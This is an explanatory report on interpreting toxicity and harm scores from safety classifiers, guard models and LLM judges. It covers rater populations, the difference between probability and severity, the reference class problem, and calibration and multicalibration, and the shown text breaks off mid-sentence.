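# What a toxicity or harmfulness score means: events, populations and calibration of safety classifiers

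## What safety scores are and where readers meet them

A safety score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a machine-learning model assigns to a piece of text and that people use to gauge how toxic or harmful the text is. News sites use these scores to decide which comments to hold back. Companies that train language models use them to clean the training text, and researchers use them to compare the finished models. The score looks like a probability, and many users call it one, but people who quote it seldom say what event it is the probability of.

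In this report, a "judge model" is any learned model that rates text for toxicity, harm or policy violations. Three kinds are in common use.

### Toxicity classifiers, guard models and prompted judges

The toxicity classifier is the oldest kind. Its developers collect comments, have people mark which ones are toxic, and train a model to predict the marks for new comments. The best known is Perspective API, a free service that scores text sent by other programs. It comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes. *Bye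 Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. Detoxify, the open alternative researchers use most, was trained on comments that Jigsaw published.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a classifier that covers a wider range of content. Its documentation lists thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. The endpoint returns a score for each category and a separate yes-or-no output called "flagged".

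A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described the first of Meta's series. Llama Guard takes in a conversation and a written list of forbidden categories, and its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe". The score is the probability that the model gave to that first word. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant tells them to steal one from a zoo. The question is safe but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning, so readers need to know which of the two a score describes. Many guard models have followed. *TRACE* (2026) tabulates models released between 2023 and 2026. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters, and a few accept risk categories that the user writes.

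The last kind needs no special training. Someone simply asks a general-purpose language model to rate a text. *Watch Your Language* (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate comments for toxicity from 1 to 10 and compared the results with the median rating from five people, who had used a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation was about 0.6 for both models, so the models and the people put the comments in a broadly similar order, but this doesn't establish what a score of 8 out of 10 means. General models now also appear in the same comparisons as guard models. *UniGuard* (2026) tests GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, after converting differing sets of labels to "safe" and "unsafe".

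### Where the scores turn up

Jigsaw built Perspective for comment moderation. The Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes an add-on for news sites that sends each comment to Perspective and rejects it if the toxicity score exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default. OpenAI suggests using its own scores to filter content, send requests to human review, or act against accounts that repeatedly submit flagged material. It also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block content automatically, as the Coral plugin does with Perspective's scores.

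Readers also meet the scores in research papers, often as measurements. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 18 of them general critiques. Of the other 223, 83 tested Perspective itself as a detector and 140 used it as a measuring instrument: 50 to study online discourse, 29 to filter text before training a language model, and 61 to evaluate language models. Filtering is the least visible of these uses. The developer scores a large body of text and drops whatever the classifier flags, so the model is not trained on any harmless text that was flagged by mistake.

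Safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, turn scores for single texts into a figure for a whole model. In one of them, RealToxicityPrompts, the model under test writes 25 short continuations of each prompt and Perspective scores them all, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) explains. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. "Probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. The second name is easy to misread, because the figure can be above one half for a model that rarely writes anything toxic by this measure. If each continuation independently has a 3% chance of scoring above 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 does so is 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%.

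System cards, in which AI developers report their tests of a new model, contain similar figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a "safe completion rate", the share of test conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI picked conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports "harmless response rates" on harmful requests and over-refusal rates on benign ones. These rates summarize a language model's behavior over a set of test conversations and are not scores for individual texts, although readers may see both as numbers between 0 and 1 under the heading of safety.

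### The terms, with one comment as an example

Suppose someone comments on an article about a city budget, "Only an idiot would believe this mayor." A toxicity classifier returns 0.8, which is the comment's *score*.

A *threshold* is the score above which a site or a researcher treats a text as positive (toxic or harmful). By default, the Coral add-on rejects comments that score above 0.8, so it would not reject the remark about the mayor, which scored 0.8. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of automatic labelling, gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for Detoxify, and RealToxicityPrompts uses 0.5. A score of 0.8 would count as toxic in both studies.

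A *rater* is a person who labels texts, and a *label* is the verdict the rater gives, often a yes or a no. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), five raters judged each comment on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". The researchers tried two ways of combining the five verdicts into one, taking the highest or the median. The highest often came from a single rater who disagreed with the other four. In ToxicChat, a test set of conversations with AI systems, the label "toxic" requires agreement from at least three raters, which makes it a *majority label*. Inan and colleagues took their labels from Meta's in-house red team, which probes models for weaknesses and here applied a written list of forbidden categories. A label that an authorised reviewer assigns by such a written rule is a *policy label*. Four of five newspaper readers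 might call the remark about the mayor toxic while the newspaper's own rules permit it. The comment can then correctly have both a positive majority label and a negative policy label.

The remaining terms come from probability theory, and we can illustrate them with an invented experiment. Five raters read the same 100 comments and judge whether each one is toxic. We then draw one comment and one rater at random. The *sample space* is the set of all possible draws, here 500 pairs of a comment and a rater. An *event* is a result whose probability someone claims, such as "this rater calls this comment toxic". If the raters called the comment toxic in 60 of the 500 pairs, that event has a probability of 60/500, or 12%.

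A *conditional probability* is the probability of an event within a part of the sample space:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Ten of the 100 comments scored about 0.8. They make up 50 pairs, and the rater said yes in 35 of them, so the probability of a yes given a score of about 0.8 is 70%. This differs from the probability of such a score given a yes, which is 58%, because 35 of the 60 yes answers went to these ten comments.

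The *base rate* is the fraction of texts in a population that carry the positive label. If nine of the 100 comments got a yes from at least three raters, the base rate of the majority label is 9%. If eight of these nine are among the ten comments with scores near 0.8, then 80% of those ten have a positive majority label, although only 70% of the individual verdicts on them were positive. The two percentages differ only because they measure different events for the same comments, scores and raters.

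The base rate of unsafe content in a real collection depends heavily on who assembled it and why. Of the 13,997 prompts in the Llama Guard data, the red team labelled 7,228 safe, so about 48% were unsafe, as were about 53% of the responses to those prompts. Meta started from conversations that an earlier project had gathered to study harmful behaviour, so there is no reason to expect half of ordinary messages to be unsafe.

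### Four readings of 0.8

Back to the mayor. People who see the 0.8 tend to read it in one of four ways.

| Reading | What the claim is about | How one would check it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 readers would object | This comment and a population of readers | Ask a sample of those readers about this comment |
| 80% of such comments break the rules | A group of comments with similar scores, and a policy | Have reviewers apply the policy to the group |
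| The model is 80% sure | The model's own output | Look at how the model computes the number |
| The comment is 80% as bad as can be | How severe this comment is | Place it on a severity scale with a fixed top |

All of these readings appear in print. MIT Technology Review wrote of an early version of Perspective that one sentence "was 79 percent toxic", which sounds like a measure of how bad the sentence is. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported that the same tool gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of being "toxic". Perspective's website described the score as the likelihood that someone will perceive the text as toxic, and OpenAI's documentation describes its scores as the model's confidence. Researchers also mix the readings. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) first calls the scores of two such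 services a perceived likelihood of offensive or harmful language, and then uses them to sort test cases by severity.

One reading of a score can be correct while another is wrong. Suppose ten comments all score 0.8. If every reader objects to eight of them, no reader objects to the other two, and the site's rules forbid only those eight, then 80% of the comments break the rules, but there is no comment to which exactly 8 in 10 readers object. Suppose instead that all ten are rude remarks about politicians, which the site allows, and that 8 in 10 readers object to each one. Then the reading about readers is correct for every comment, but none of the comments breaks the rules.

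Severity differs from both. Most readers might call the remark about the mayor toxic if they had to answer yes or no, yet put it near the bottom of a five-step scale. Coded language can be severe even though few readers would recognise it as toxic. MIT Technology Review found that "Trump sucks" scored 96 percent and the neo-Nazi code "14/88" only 5 percent. Those scores make no sense as a ranking by severity, but they could conceivably estimate how many passers-by would object, since a reader who does not know the code sees only two numbers and a slash. Very different texts can also get nearly the same high score. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) shows three passages written by a language model that Detoxify scored at 0.995 or more, all within 0.003 of one another. In one of them a woman shouts that something is crazy, with an expletive. The paper reports that a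 wide range of toxic text reaches this ceiling, where the score can no longer distinguish bad text from very bad text.

Unlike the other readings of a score, "the model is 80% sure" describes only the model's output, so no reader or rulebook can make it false. If Llama Guard gives the word "unsafe" a probability of 0.8, the statement is true even if nobody who sees the comment is bothered by it. "Sure" is a figure of speech for that probability. Whether 80% of texts that score 0.8 turn out to be harmful is a question of calibration, and only a comparison with human labels can answer it.

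The difference affects whose comments a moderator removes. If a score of 0.8 means that 80% of the comments with that score break the rules, a site that removes them all will remove one in five wrongly, and it can decide whether that error rate is acceptable. If the score means that 80% of readers would object to a comment, the site knows how readers would react but not yet how many removals would be wrong. A site that gives longer suspensions for higher scores is assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that the score measures severity.

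Reported harm rates depend just as much on how the scores are interpreted. If every answer from a language model scores 0.8, counting the answers above 0.5 gives a harm rate of 100%, while treating each score as the probability of a violation gives 80%. If the score measures severity, there is no harm rate until someone decides how severe an answer must be to count as harmful. The interpretation can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model's answers all score 0.4, while half of another's score 0 and half score 0.6. The second model looks safer by average score, at 0.3 against 0.4, but 50% of its answers score above 0.5, compared with none of the first model's.

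## Which event and which population the score refers to

Anyone unsure what 0.8 means can try to complete the sentence "0.8 is the probability that ... when ... is drawn from ...". The first gap takes the event, the second takes whatever changes from one draw to the next, and the third takes the population it comes from. For the remark about the mayor, one version is "0.8 is the probability that a reader calls this comment toxic when a reader is drawn from the newspaper's subscribers". Another is "0.8 is the probability that a comment breaks the rules when a comment is drawn from all those that scored 0.8 last month". Both claims are sensible, but the newspaper would need different data to test each.

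### Texts, raters and occasions

The invented experiment with 500 comment-rater pairs ignored that people are inconsistent. Someone may call a comment toxic on Monday but not on Friday, after reading fifty worse ones. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), a study of toxic-text datasets, found annotators who had given different labels to similar texts. The systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that researchers rarely report how often a person gives the same text the same label twice, so nobody knows how common this inconsistency is.

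The full sample space therefore consists of triples (x, r, t): a text x, a rater r and an occasion t. The verdict Y is 1 if that rater gives that text the positive label on that occasion, and 0 otherwise. We also need a sampling rule that sets how often each text, rater and occasion comes up. Educational testing has long used a similar scheme, generalizability theory, which splits the error in a score into parts that come from raters, test items and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and machine grading of a Chinese exam.

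Two conditional probabilities on this space are easy to confuse. The first, P(Y = 1 | X = x), holds the text fixed and averages over raters and occasions. If every rater always repeated the same verdict, and all raters were equally likely to be drawn for that text, it would equal the *rater share*, the fraction of raters in the pool who would give the text the positive label. The second holds only the score fixed, and averages over texts as well:

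P(Y = 1 | S = s) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x) · P(X = x | S = s)

The sum runs over all texts with score s and weights each one by how often it occurs. The formula holds however the raters are chosen, but how they are chosen affects what P(Y = 1 | X = x) means. In a study that assigns comments to raters at random, it describes the whole pool of raters. On a website where readers choose their own articles, it describes the people who tend to read that text, who may object more or less often than the whole pool would.

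Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to both direct insults and friendly swearing, and that 90% of raters object to the insults but only 30% object to the swearing. On a news site, five in six of the comments with that score are insults and the rest are friendly swearing, so the probability that a rater objects is (5/6 × 0.9) + (1/6 × 0.3) = 0.80. On a gaming forum, only one in six is an insult, so the probability is 0.40. The score of 0.8 is correct on the news site but twice the actual probability on the forum, although the classifier and the raters are the same.

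### Five events the score could describe

The simplest event is that *a randomly drawn rater objects*. To check the score for one comment, a researcher asks many people from the pool the same question about that comment. With 100 people, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Three people are far too few, because the only possible results are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If only one person in ten would object to a comment, there is still a 27% chance that at least one of three raters objects and the comment gets 0.33 or more. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* points out that similar texts can get different toxicity values largely because different numbers of people rated them.

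Checking the claim for a group of comments takes less work per comment. The researcher draws 400 comments that scored about 0.8 and asks one randomly chosen person about each. This estimates the group's figure to within about 4 points but reveals almost nothing about any single comment. In both cases, the researcher has to specify the pool of people the raters are drawn from. Only 50% of the participants in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* agreed that content was toxic when Perspective rated it 90% likely to be toxic. A gap like that can come from the classifier, from a difference between rater pools, or from both.

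A different event is that *a majority of n raters objects*. If a fraction q of a large pool would object, and we draw five people independently, the probability that at least three of them object is

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

For q = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. For q = 0.8, the sum is 0.94. The table shows that a vote exaggerates the pool's leaning in either direction.

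| Rater share | At least 3 of 5 object | At least 1 of 5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | more than 0.99 |

The last column applies when a dataset's creators mark a text as toxic if anyone on the panel objects. The chance of a majority also depends on the size of the panel. With nine raters instead of five, a share of 0.6 gives a majority 73% of the time, and with very large panels it almost always does.

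To check the majority event for a group of comments, the researcher must give each comment its own panel of five and record the vote. Applying the formula to the group's average rater share can give the wrong rate. If every comment has a share of 0.8, 94% will get a positive vote. If 80% of the comments have a share of 1 and the rest have a share of 0, the average is still 0.8, but only 80% will get a positive vote.

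For a moderator, the event of interest is usually that *a policy reviewer*, someone authorised to apply the policy, *finds a violation*. To check a score of 0.8, the site draws comments that scored about 0.8, hides the scores, and has reviewers rule on each comment with the context they would normally see. The event also depends on which version of the rules is in force. If the site bans insults against politicians in June, reviewers may start to find violations in comments they would have passed in May, and the correct value for comments with the same score then changes. When one senior reviewer makes the final decision and always rules the same way on the same comment, each comment either breaks the rules or doesn't, so a figure like 80% can only describe the share of violations in a group of comments.

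The event that *the judge model outputs "unsafe" again on a repeated run* involves no person. It can be checked by giving the same model the same text and instructions many times and counting the verdicts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three runs per item, noting that a single run cannot show how much results vary between runs. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable word, so a judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.51 should output "unsafe" every time. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that this setting hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

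Even a perfectly repeatable verdict may depend on which judge is chosen. Messing had three judge models rate 141 answers to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, then divided the variance of the average rating among its sources. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, and disagreement between judges about particular answers for another 16.7%. Noise between repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%, because it mostly cancels out in an average. This noise matters more for single answers, and it varied with the subject. The variance between runs was 0.001 for specialised advice and 0.033 for sex crimes. For a yes-or-no verdict, 0.033 corresponds to about one run in thirty coming out differently. The claim that a judge would repeat its "unsafe" verdict is therefore much weaker than the claim that another judge would agree, and testing the second claim requires sampling judges as well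 as runs.

The last event is that *someone is harmed*. Perspective API's definition of toxicity includes a consequence, that someone is likely to leave the discussion, but the service describes its scores as based on "perceived impact". A rating study can only measure perceived impact, because raters read a comment in a labelling tool and give an opinion. They are usually not the people the comment was aimed at, and the study doesn't track what happens to those people. If nine in ten raters predict that a comment would drive someone away, the study has measured the share of raters who make that prediction, not whether anyone left.

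Researchers would have to sample outcomes to measure the harm itself. They could show a comment to some randomly chosen readers, withhold it from others, and compare how many leave. Without the second group, they could not tell how many would have left anyway. Such an experiment is hard to justify for serious threats, and rare harms would require a very large number of readers. Surveys are easier to run. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes the Perspective project's own case for its work, which cites a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone harassed. This finding concerns what people did, so it is closer to a measure of harm than a rating is. But 27% is a share of users and cannot be converted into a probability for a particular comment.

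The probability that someone is harmed also depends on how many people see the text. If a comment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of driving away each reader, independently of the others, the chance that it drives away at least one of ten readers is 1%. With a thousand readers, that chance is 63%. A model that receives only the text has no information about the size of the audience.

The remark about the mayor could therefore have several correct scores at once. If 80% of subscribers would call it toxic, the correct score is 0.80 for the event that a random subscriber calls it toxic, and 0.94 for the event that a majority of five random subscribers do. If the newspaper's rules permit the remark but one reviewer in fifty misapplies them, the correct score for a reviewer marking it as a violation is 0.02. If a judge model prints "unsafe" on every run, the correct score for it printing "unsafe" again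 is 1. No one has collected the data needed to estimate the probability that the remark causes harm.

### Probability and severity

The share of raters who object to a message does not measure its severity, as with the neo-Nazi code that few readers would recognise. Almost everyone recognises "You are an idiot" as an insult, but few would call it grave. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its moderation service uses it as an example of content that the system correctly flags at severity level 2, or "low". Suppose a stranger writes to a parent, "Say hi to Rosie at the Elm Street bus stop." Most raters would see a friendly message, and only someone who knows that Rosie is the parent's young daughter would see a threat. If 95% of raters object to the insult and 10% to the message about Rosie, the correct scores for "a random rater objects" are 0.95 and 0.10. A moderator who reviews messages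 from the highest score down will reach the threat long after the insult.

We can still ask questions about severity that have probabilities as answers, such as how likely a random rater is to put a text at level 4 or above. But the answer depends on how strict the raters are as well as on the text. Rasch models, which come from educational testing, are one way to separate the two. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses them to place social media comments, survey questions and raters on a common scale. In the simplest version, the log-odds of a yes equal the comment's severity minus the severity that this rater requires to answer yes to this question. When the two are equal, the probability of a yes is 50%. If the rater then becomes stricter and the required severity falls by one unit, the probability rises to 73%, although the comment is no worse. If nearly all the raters miss the threat in the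 message about Rosie, though, even a Rasch model will place that message near the harmless end of the scale.

Google's two sets of documentation for its Gemini models differ on severity. According to *Safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who use the Gemini API, the filters rate the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. They block content based on that probability, not its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but a developer might consider the second more severe. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

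Gemini on Google Cloud, on the platform formerly called Vertex AI, can return two scores for each category of harm. Google's *Safety and content filters* defines the probability score as the likelihood that a response is associated with the harm, and the severity score as how harmful the response might be. Both run from 0 to 1, and either can be high while the other is low. In Google's sample output, a response blocked as dangerous content has a probability score of 0.95 (high) and a severity score of 0.43 (medium) in that category. For hate speech, the same response has a probability score of 0.11 (negligible) and a severity score of 0.28 (low).

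The choice of method changes the outcome for the hate-speech scores in this example. With SEVERITY, the default in the API, a filter on its strictest setting blocks a response if either score is rated "low" or above, so the severity of 0.28 would be enough. With PROBABILITY, the filter would not block the response for hate speech. Customers who set the filters in the web console can't use severity. Google's definitions don't complete the sentence at the start of this section either, because "associated with the harm" leaves open who decides that and which responses the probability applies to.

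Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns a severity level rather than a probability. Its predecessor sorted each type of content into two classes, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. The current service grades text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from 0 to 7, or on request using only 0, 2, 4 and 6. Microsoft's technical reference, *Content Safety Service*, defines each result as a category and a whole-number severity. A customer who receives a 4 can't tell whether the model assigned most of the probability to 4 or split it between 2 and 6. Dividing the 4 by 7 gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number isn't a probability.

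Microsoft's *Harm categories* says the level is meant to indicate "the severity of the consequences of showing the flagged content". However, Microsoft defines the levels by written descriptions and examples, not by measuring those consequences, which a rating study could not do. For violence, "Some people just need to be slapped" illustrates level 3, and level 7 covers the glorification of extreme violence. A higher level does not always mean greater harm. Level 2 for hate includes "positive characterization or protection of the identity groups", so a comment at that level need not be hostile.

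A customer can check these levels by having people apply the same descriptions to a sample of the customer's own texts, then comparing their levels with the service's. In the *Transparency Note*, Microsoft suggests starting with 50 texts per category and gives no general accuracy figure, because performance depends on the use and the data. Customers also need to be careful when they set a threshold, because Microsoft's guide to Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, appears to describe the settings the wrong way round. It calls "low" the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive, but "low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "high" flags only the most severe content.

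### Questions for the documentation

Someone who has a score in hand can look for answers to these questions:

- What exactly has to happen for the event to count as a yes, and what question or written rule decides it?
- Whose verdict is it? If several people or models voted, how many were there, and how many had to agree?
- Where did the texts come from, and do they resemble the ones now being scored?
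- Does the number describe this text, or all texts with the same score?
- Is it a probability, a severity level, or some mixture of the two?
- Has anyone compared the scores with fresh verdicts of the same kind, and on which texts?

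## What kind of probability a score for one text can be

Even with all those questions answered, a probability for a single comment is hard to interpret. A newspaper can count how many of last month's comments broke its rules, but the remark about the mayor appears only once, in one wording, under one article, so there is no rate to count for it. Statisticians and philosophers have long disagreed about what a probability for a single case means, and the answer affects what a reader can do with the 0.8.

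### Frequencies, beliefs and tendencies

On the *frequency* interpretation, a probability is a share of cases. If 40,000 of a newspaper's 50,000 subscribers would call the remark toxic, the share is 0.8. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes a share of a finite collection, like this one, from the value that a share approaches in an endless series of trials. The two agree here, because if we kept drawing subscribers at random and asking each one, the share who called the remark toxic would approach 0.8.

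A *degree of belief* measures how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows, and is usually tested with a bet. Someone who believes to degree 0.8 that the remark breaks the rules would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does. Two editors with different information can hold different degrees of belief about the same comment without either making a mistake. A classifier doesn't bet, so on this interpretation its 0.8 becomes a probability only when someone adopts it as their own degree of belief. An editor who has nothing but the score can reasonably do that, but an editor who has read the remark and knows that the paper permits insults against politicians can't, because the classifier had no access to the paper's rules.

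A *propensity* is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, as a loaded die tends to land on six. The philosopher Karl Popper championed this idea in 1959. Showing the remark to a randomly drawn subscriber could have a 0.8 propensity to produce a yes, and so could showing it to one particular subscriber whose verdicts change with her mood. But nobody can observe a propensity in a single trial, and Dawid finds little guidance on how to work out its value except from frequencies.

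Propensities also fit badly with the way moderators use scores. A moderator wants to know the probability that a comment breaks the rules, given its score, and it is hard to see how that probability could be a propensity. An insult may have a tendency to make a classifier return 0.8, but the score has no tendency to make the comment insulting. *The propensity theory* (2007) lists such "inverse probabilities" among the theory's problems, which arise because conditional probabilities can be taken in either direction while causation runs in only one. It tries to solve the problem by rebuilding the theory on causes.

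### Disagreement among raters and ignorance of the answer

Which interpretation fits best depends mostly on the event. If the event is that a random subscriber objects to the remark, the probability for this one text is a frequency, the share of subscribers who would object. Asking more subscribers makes the estimate of that share more precise, but doesn't push it towards 0 or 1, because subscribers disagree.

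If the event is that the remark breaks the newspaper's rules, as one consistent senior editor applies them, the answer is already yes or no. More evidence then does push the probability towards 0 or 1, and her ruling takes it all the way. Until then, 0.8 can only express the uncertainty of someone who doesn't know the answer. (Some rules are so vague that there may be no answer until she gives one. A newspaper with such a rule could ask what share of its trained reviewers would find a violation, but then it has changed the event and is back to a frequency.)

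The two kinds of uncertainty can also occur together, because the rater share is itself unknown until someone asks the subscribers. Suppose one editor is sure that exactly 80% of subscribers would object to a remark. Another thinks the remark may contain a local joke. She gives an 80% chance that nobody gets the joke and everyone objects, and a 20% chance that everyone gets it and nobody objects. Both editors expect a random subscriber to object with probability 0.8, so a score of 0.8 doesn't distinguish between their beliefs. But the first editor gives a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 that two random subscribers would both object, while the second gives 0.80. After a single objection, the second editor should be certain that the next subscriber will object too, while the first should still give a probability of 0.8.

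A theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which Dawid explains, connects beliefs with frequencies. If someone considers the order of the subscribers' answers irrelevant, however long the series gets, then to be consistent they must believe that the share of yes answers will settle at some value. They must also treat the answers as independent draws once that value is known. Someone who thinks all probabilities are degrees of belief can therefore still talk about an unknown rater share.

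The kind of uncertainty also determines whether an error bar makes sense. "Between 0.75 and 0.85" is a reasonable estimate of a rater share, but the range adds nothing for the editor's ruling, which will be yes or no. Dawid criticises a paper on predicting violence for this kind of mistake. The paper used the example of a card player who wins 75% of deals, and gave a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 99% for a single deal. The player either wins the deal or loses it, and the 75% already describes that uncertainty.

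*Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* disputes that frequencies are a safer basis for probability. It argues that every probability is about a single case at the moment someone uses it. A patient deciding whether to take a risk has one decision to make, and long-run frequencies matter only if they are relevant to that decision. The same is true for a moderator judging one comment. The paper concludes that probability concerns what people know. Dawid also leans towards degrees of belief, but he denies that there are any objective individual risks to compare them with. He would test a forecaster by checking a large number of forecasts against what happened.

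I find it hard to see how a moderator could avoid either half of this.

 She has to act on one comment, but she can only check the scores on many, and someone has to decide which ones.

### One comment in many groups

The remark about the mayor belongs to a large number of groups. In these invented figures, each group has a different share of comments that break the rules:

| Group | Share that break the rules |
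|---|---|
| Comments that scored about 0.8 | 80% |
| Comments that contain the word "idiot" | 55% |
| Comments about elected politicians | 6% |
| Comments by readers with five years of clean record | 2% |

The remark belongs to all four groups, and all four shares are correct. Philosophers call the question of which group to use the *reference class problem*. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the other interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that switching to degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem, because a sensible person still has to decide which facts should shape the belief.

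Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. We could estimate his risk of failing from his own results in other subjects, or from other students' results in statistics. Both estimates are defensible, and they will usually differ.

Using the narrowest group does not solve the problem, because each added detail leaves fewer comments to count. The group might first narrow to comments about politicians that contain "idiot", scored about 0.8 and came from long-standing readers, but eventually only the remark itself is left. Its share is then 0 or 1, which is the answer the newspaper was trying to predict. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that the frequency interpretation fails in this way whenever the data describe each individual uniquely. This happens quickly with text, since few comments longer than a sentence appear twice.

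### Why calibration does not choose the group

Calibration compares scores with observed frequencies, but it doesn't identify a single correct score for a text, because very different scores can all be calibrated. Suppose 9% of a site's comments are toxic by majority label, and a program returns 0.09 for every comment regardless of its text. The program is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 9% of the comments that score 0.09 are toxic, but its scores can't distinguish toxic comments from the rest.

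A program that returns 1 for every toxic comment and 0 for every other one is also perfectly calibrated, as is one that returns the share of toxic comments for the article's topic. The three programs may score the same comment 0.09, 1 and 0.15. Dawid gives a similar example of two weather forecasters who both pass the calibration test in a place where it rains every second day. One always announces a 50% chance of rain, and the other always predicts correctly whether it will rain.

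A score can also be calibrated overall but wrong for particular groups, in ways that matter a great deal to the people affected. Suppose 2,000 comments all score 0.6, half of them in dialect A and half in dialect B. Reviewers find that 300 of the 1,000 comments in dialect A break the rules, as do 900 of the 1,000 in dialect B. That is 1,200 of 2,000, or 60%, so the score is calibrated overall. But it is too high for dialect A, where the correct figure is 0.3, and too low for dialect B, where it is 0.9. A site that removes everything above 0.5 would wrongly remove 700 comments in dialect A and 100 in dialect B.

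No formula that takes only the score as input can fix this, because it will turn every 0.6 into the same new number. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) reports this problem in a toxicity classifier. With ordinary training, the classifier's calibration error was 0.013 overall, but it was significantly miscalibrated on every identity subgroup, with errors between 0.029 and 0.134. A single correction applied to all the scores failed because the errors were not uniform. A training method designed to protect the worst-off group removed the differences between groups, but only by making the scores badly calibrated for everyone, with an overall error of 0.118.

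Language models that estimate probabilities have similar problems outside moderation. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) had models estimate the probability that people earned more than $50,000 a year. In the worst case, Black people received scores 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true probability of a high income.

The problem in the dialect example can also arise with groups of answers, such as those reached through different styles of reasoning. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined scores for whether a model's answers were correct. For computer-security questions with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were right, so the scores seemed well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible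 answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest, even though the average scores of the two sets were within a percentage point of each other.

### Calibration on many groups at once

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, responded to this weakness by demanding more. They start from a list of groups, which may overlap, and require the scores to be calibrated within each group. They call this *multicalibration*. In the notation of the previous section, with α as the permitted error, it requires

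|P(Y = 1 | S = s, X in G) − s| ≤ α

for every group G on the list and every score s. The full definition lets a fraction α of each group escape the requirement, since some scores are too rare to check. A score of 0.6 for both dialects fails if the dialects are on the list and α is below 0.3. The constant score of 0.09 fails as soon as the list includes a group with a clearly different base rate.

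The method for correcting the scores is fairly simple:

1. Start with any set of scores, and sort them into narrow bins.
2. For each group and each bin, compare the average score with the share of positive labels in a sample.
3. If the gap is too large, shift the scores of that group in that bin by the size of the gap.
4. Repeat until no sufficiently large group-and-bin combination has a gap above the limit.

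For the 2,000 comments, the first pass lowers dialect A's scores to 0.3 and raises dialect B's to 0.9. We can then add a third group to the list, comments with swearing, and assume they make up half of each dialect. In dialect B the violation rate is 0.9 with or without swearing, but in dialect A it is 0.5 with swearing and 0.1 without. The swearing group then has 500 comments with a score of 0.3 and a violation rate of 0.5, so the method raises their scores to 0.5. That leaves 500 comments in dialect A with a score of 0.3 and a violation rate of 0.1, so the method lowers their scores to 0.1. It needs more than one pass because correcting one group's scores can expose an error in another's.

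The corrections must eventually end, because each one reduces the sum of squared differences between the scores and the true probabilities by at least some minimum amount, and that sum can't fall below zero. Moving dialect A from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, reduces it by 1,000 × 0.3², or 90. Because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the corrected scores can have a mean squared error at most 6α above that of the original ones, and large corrections reduce the error.

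The main expense is labelled data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a sample proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

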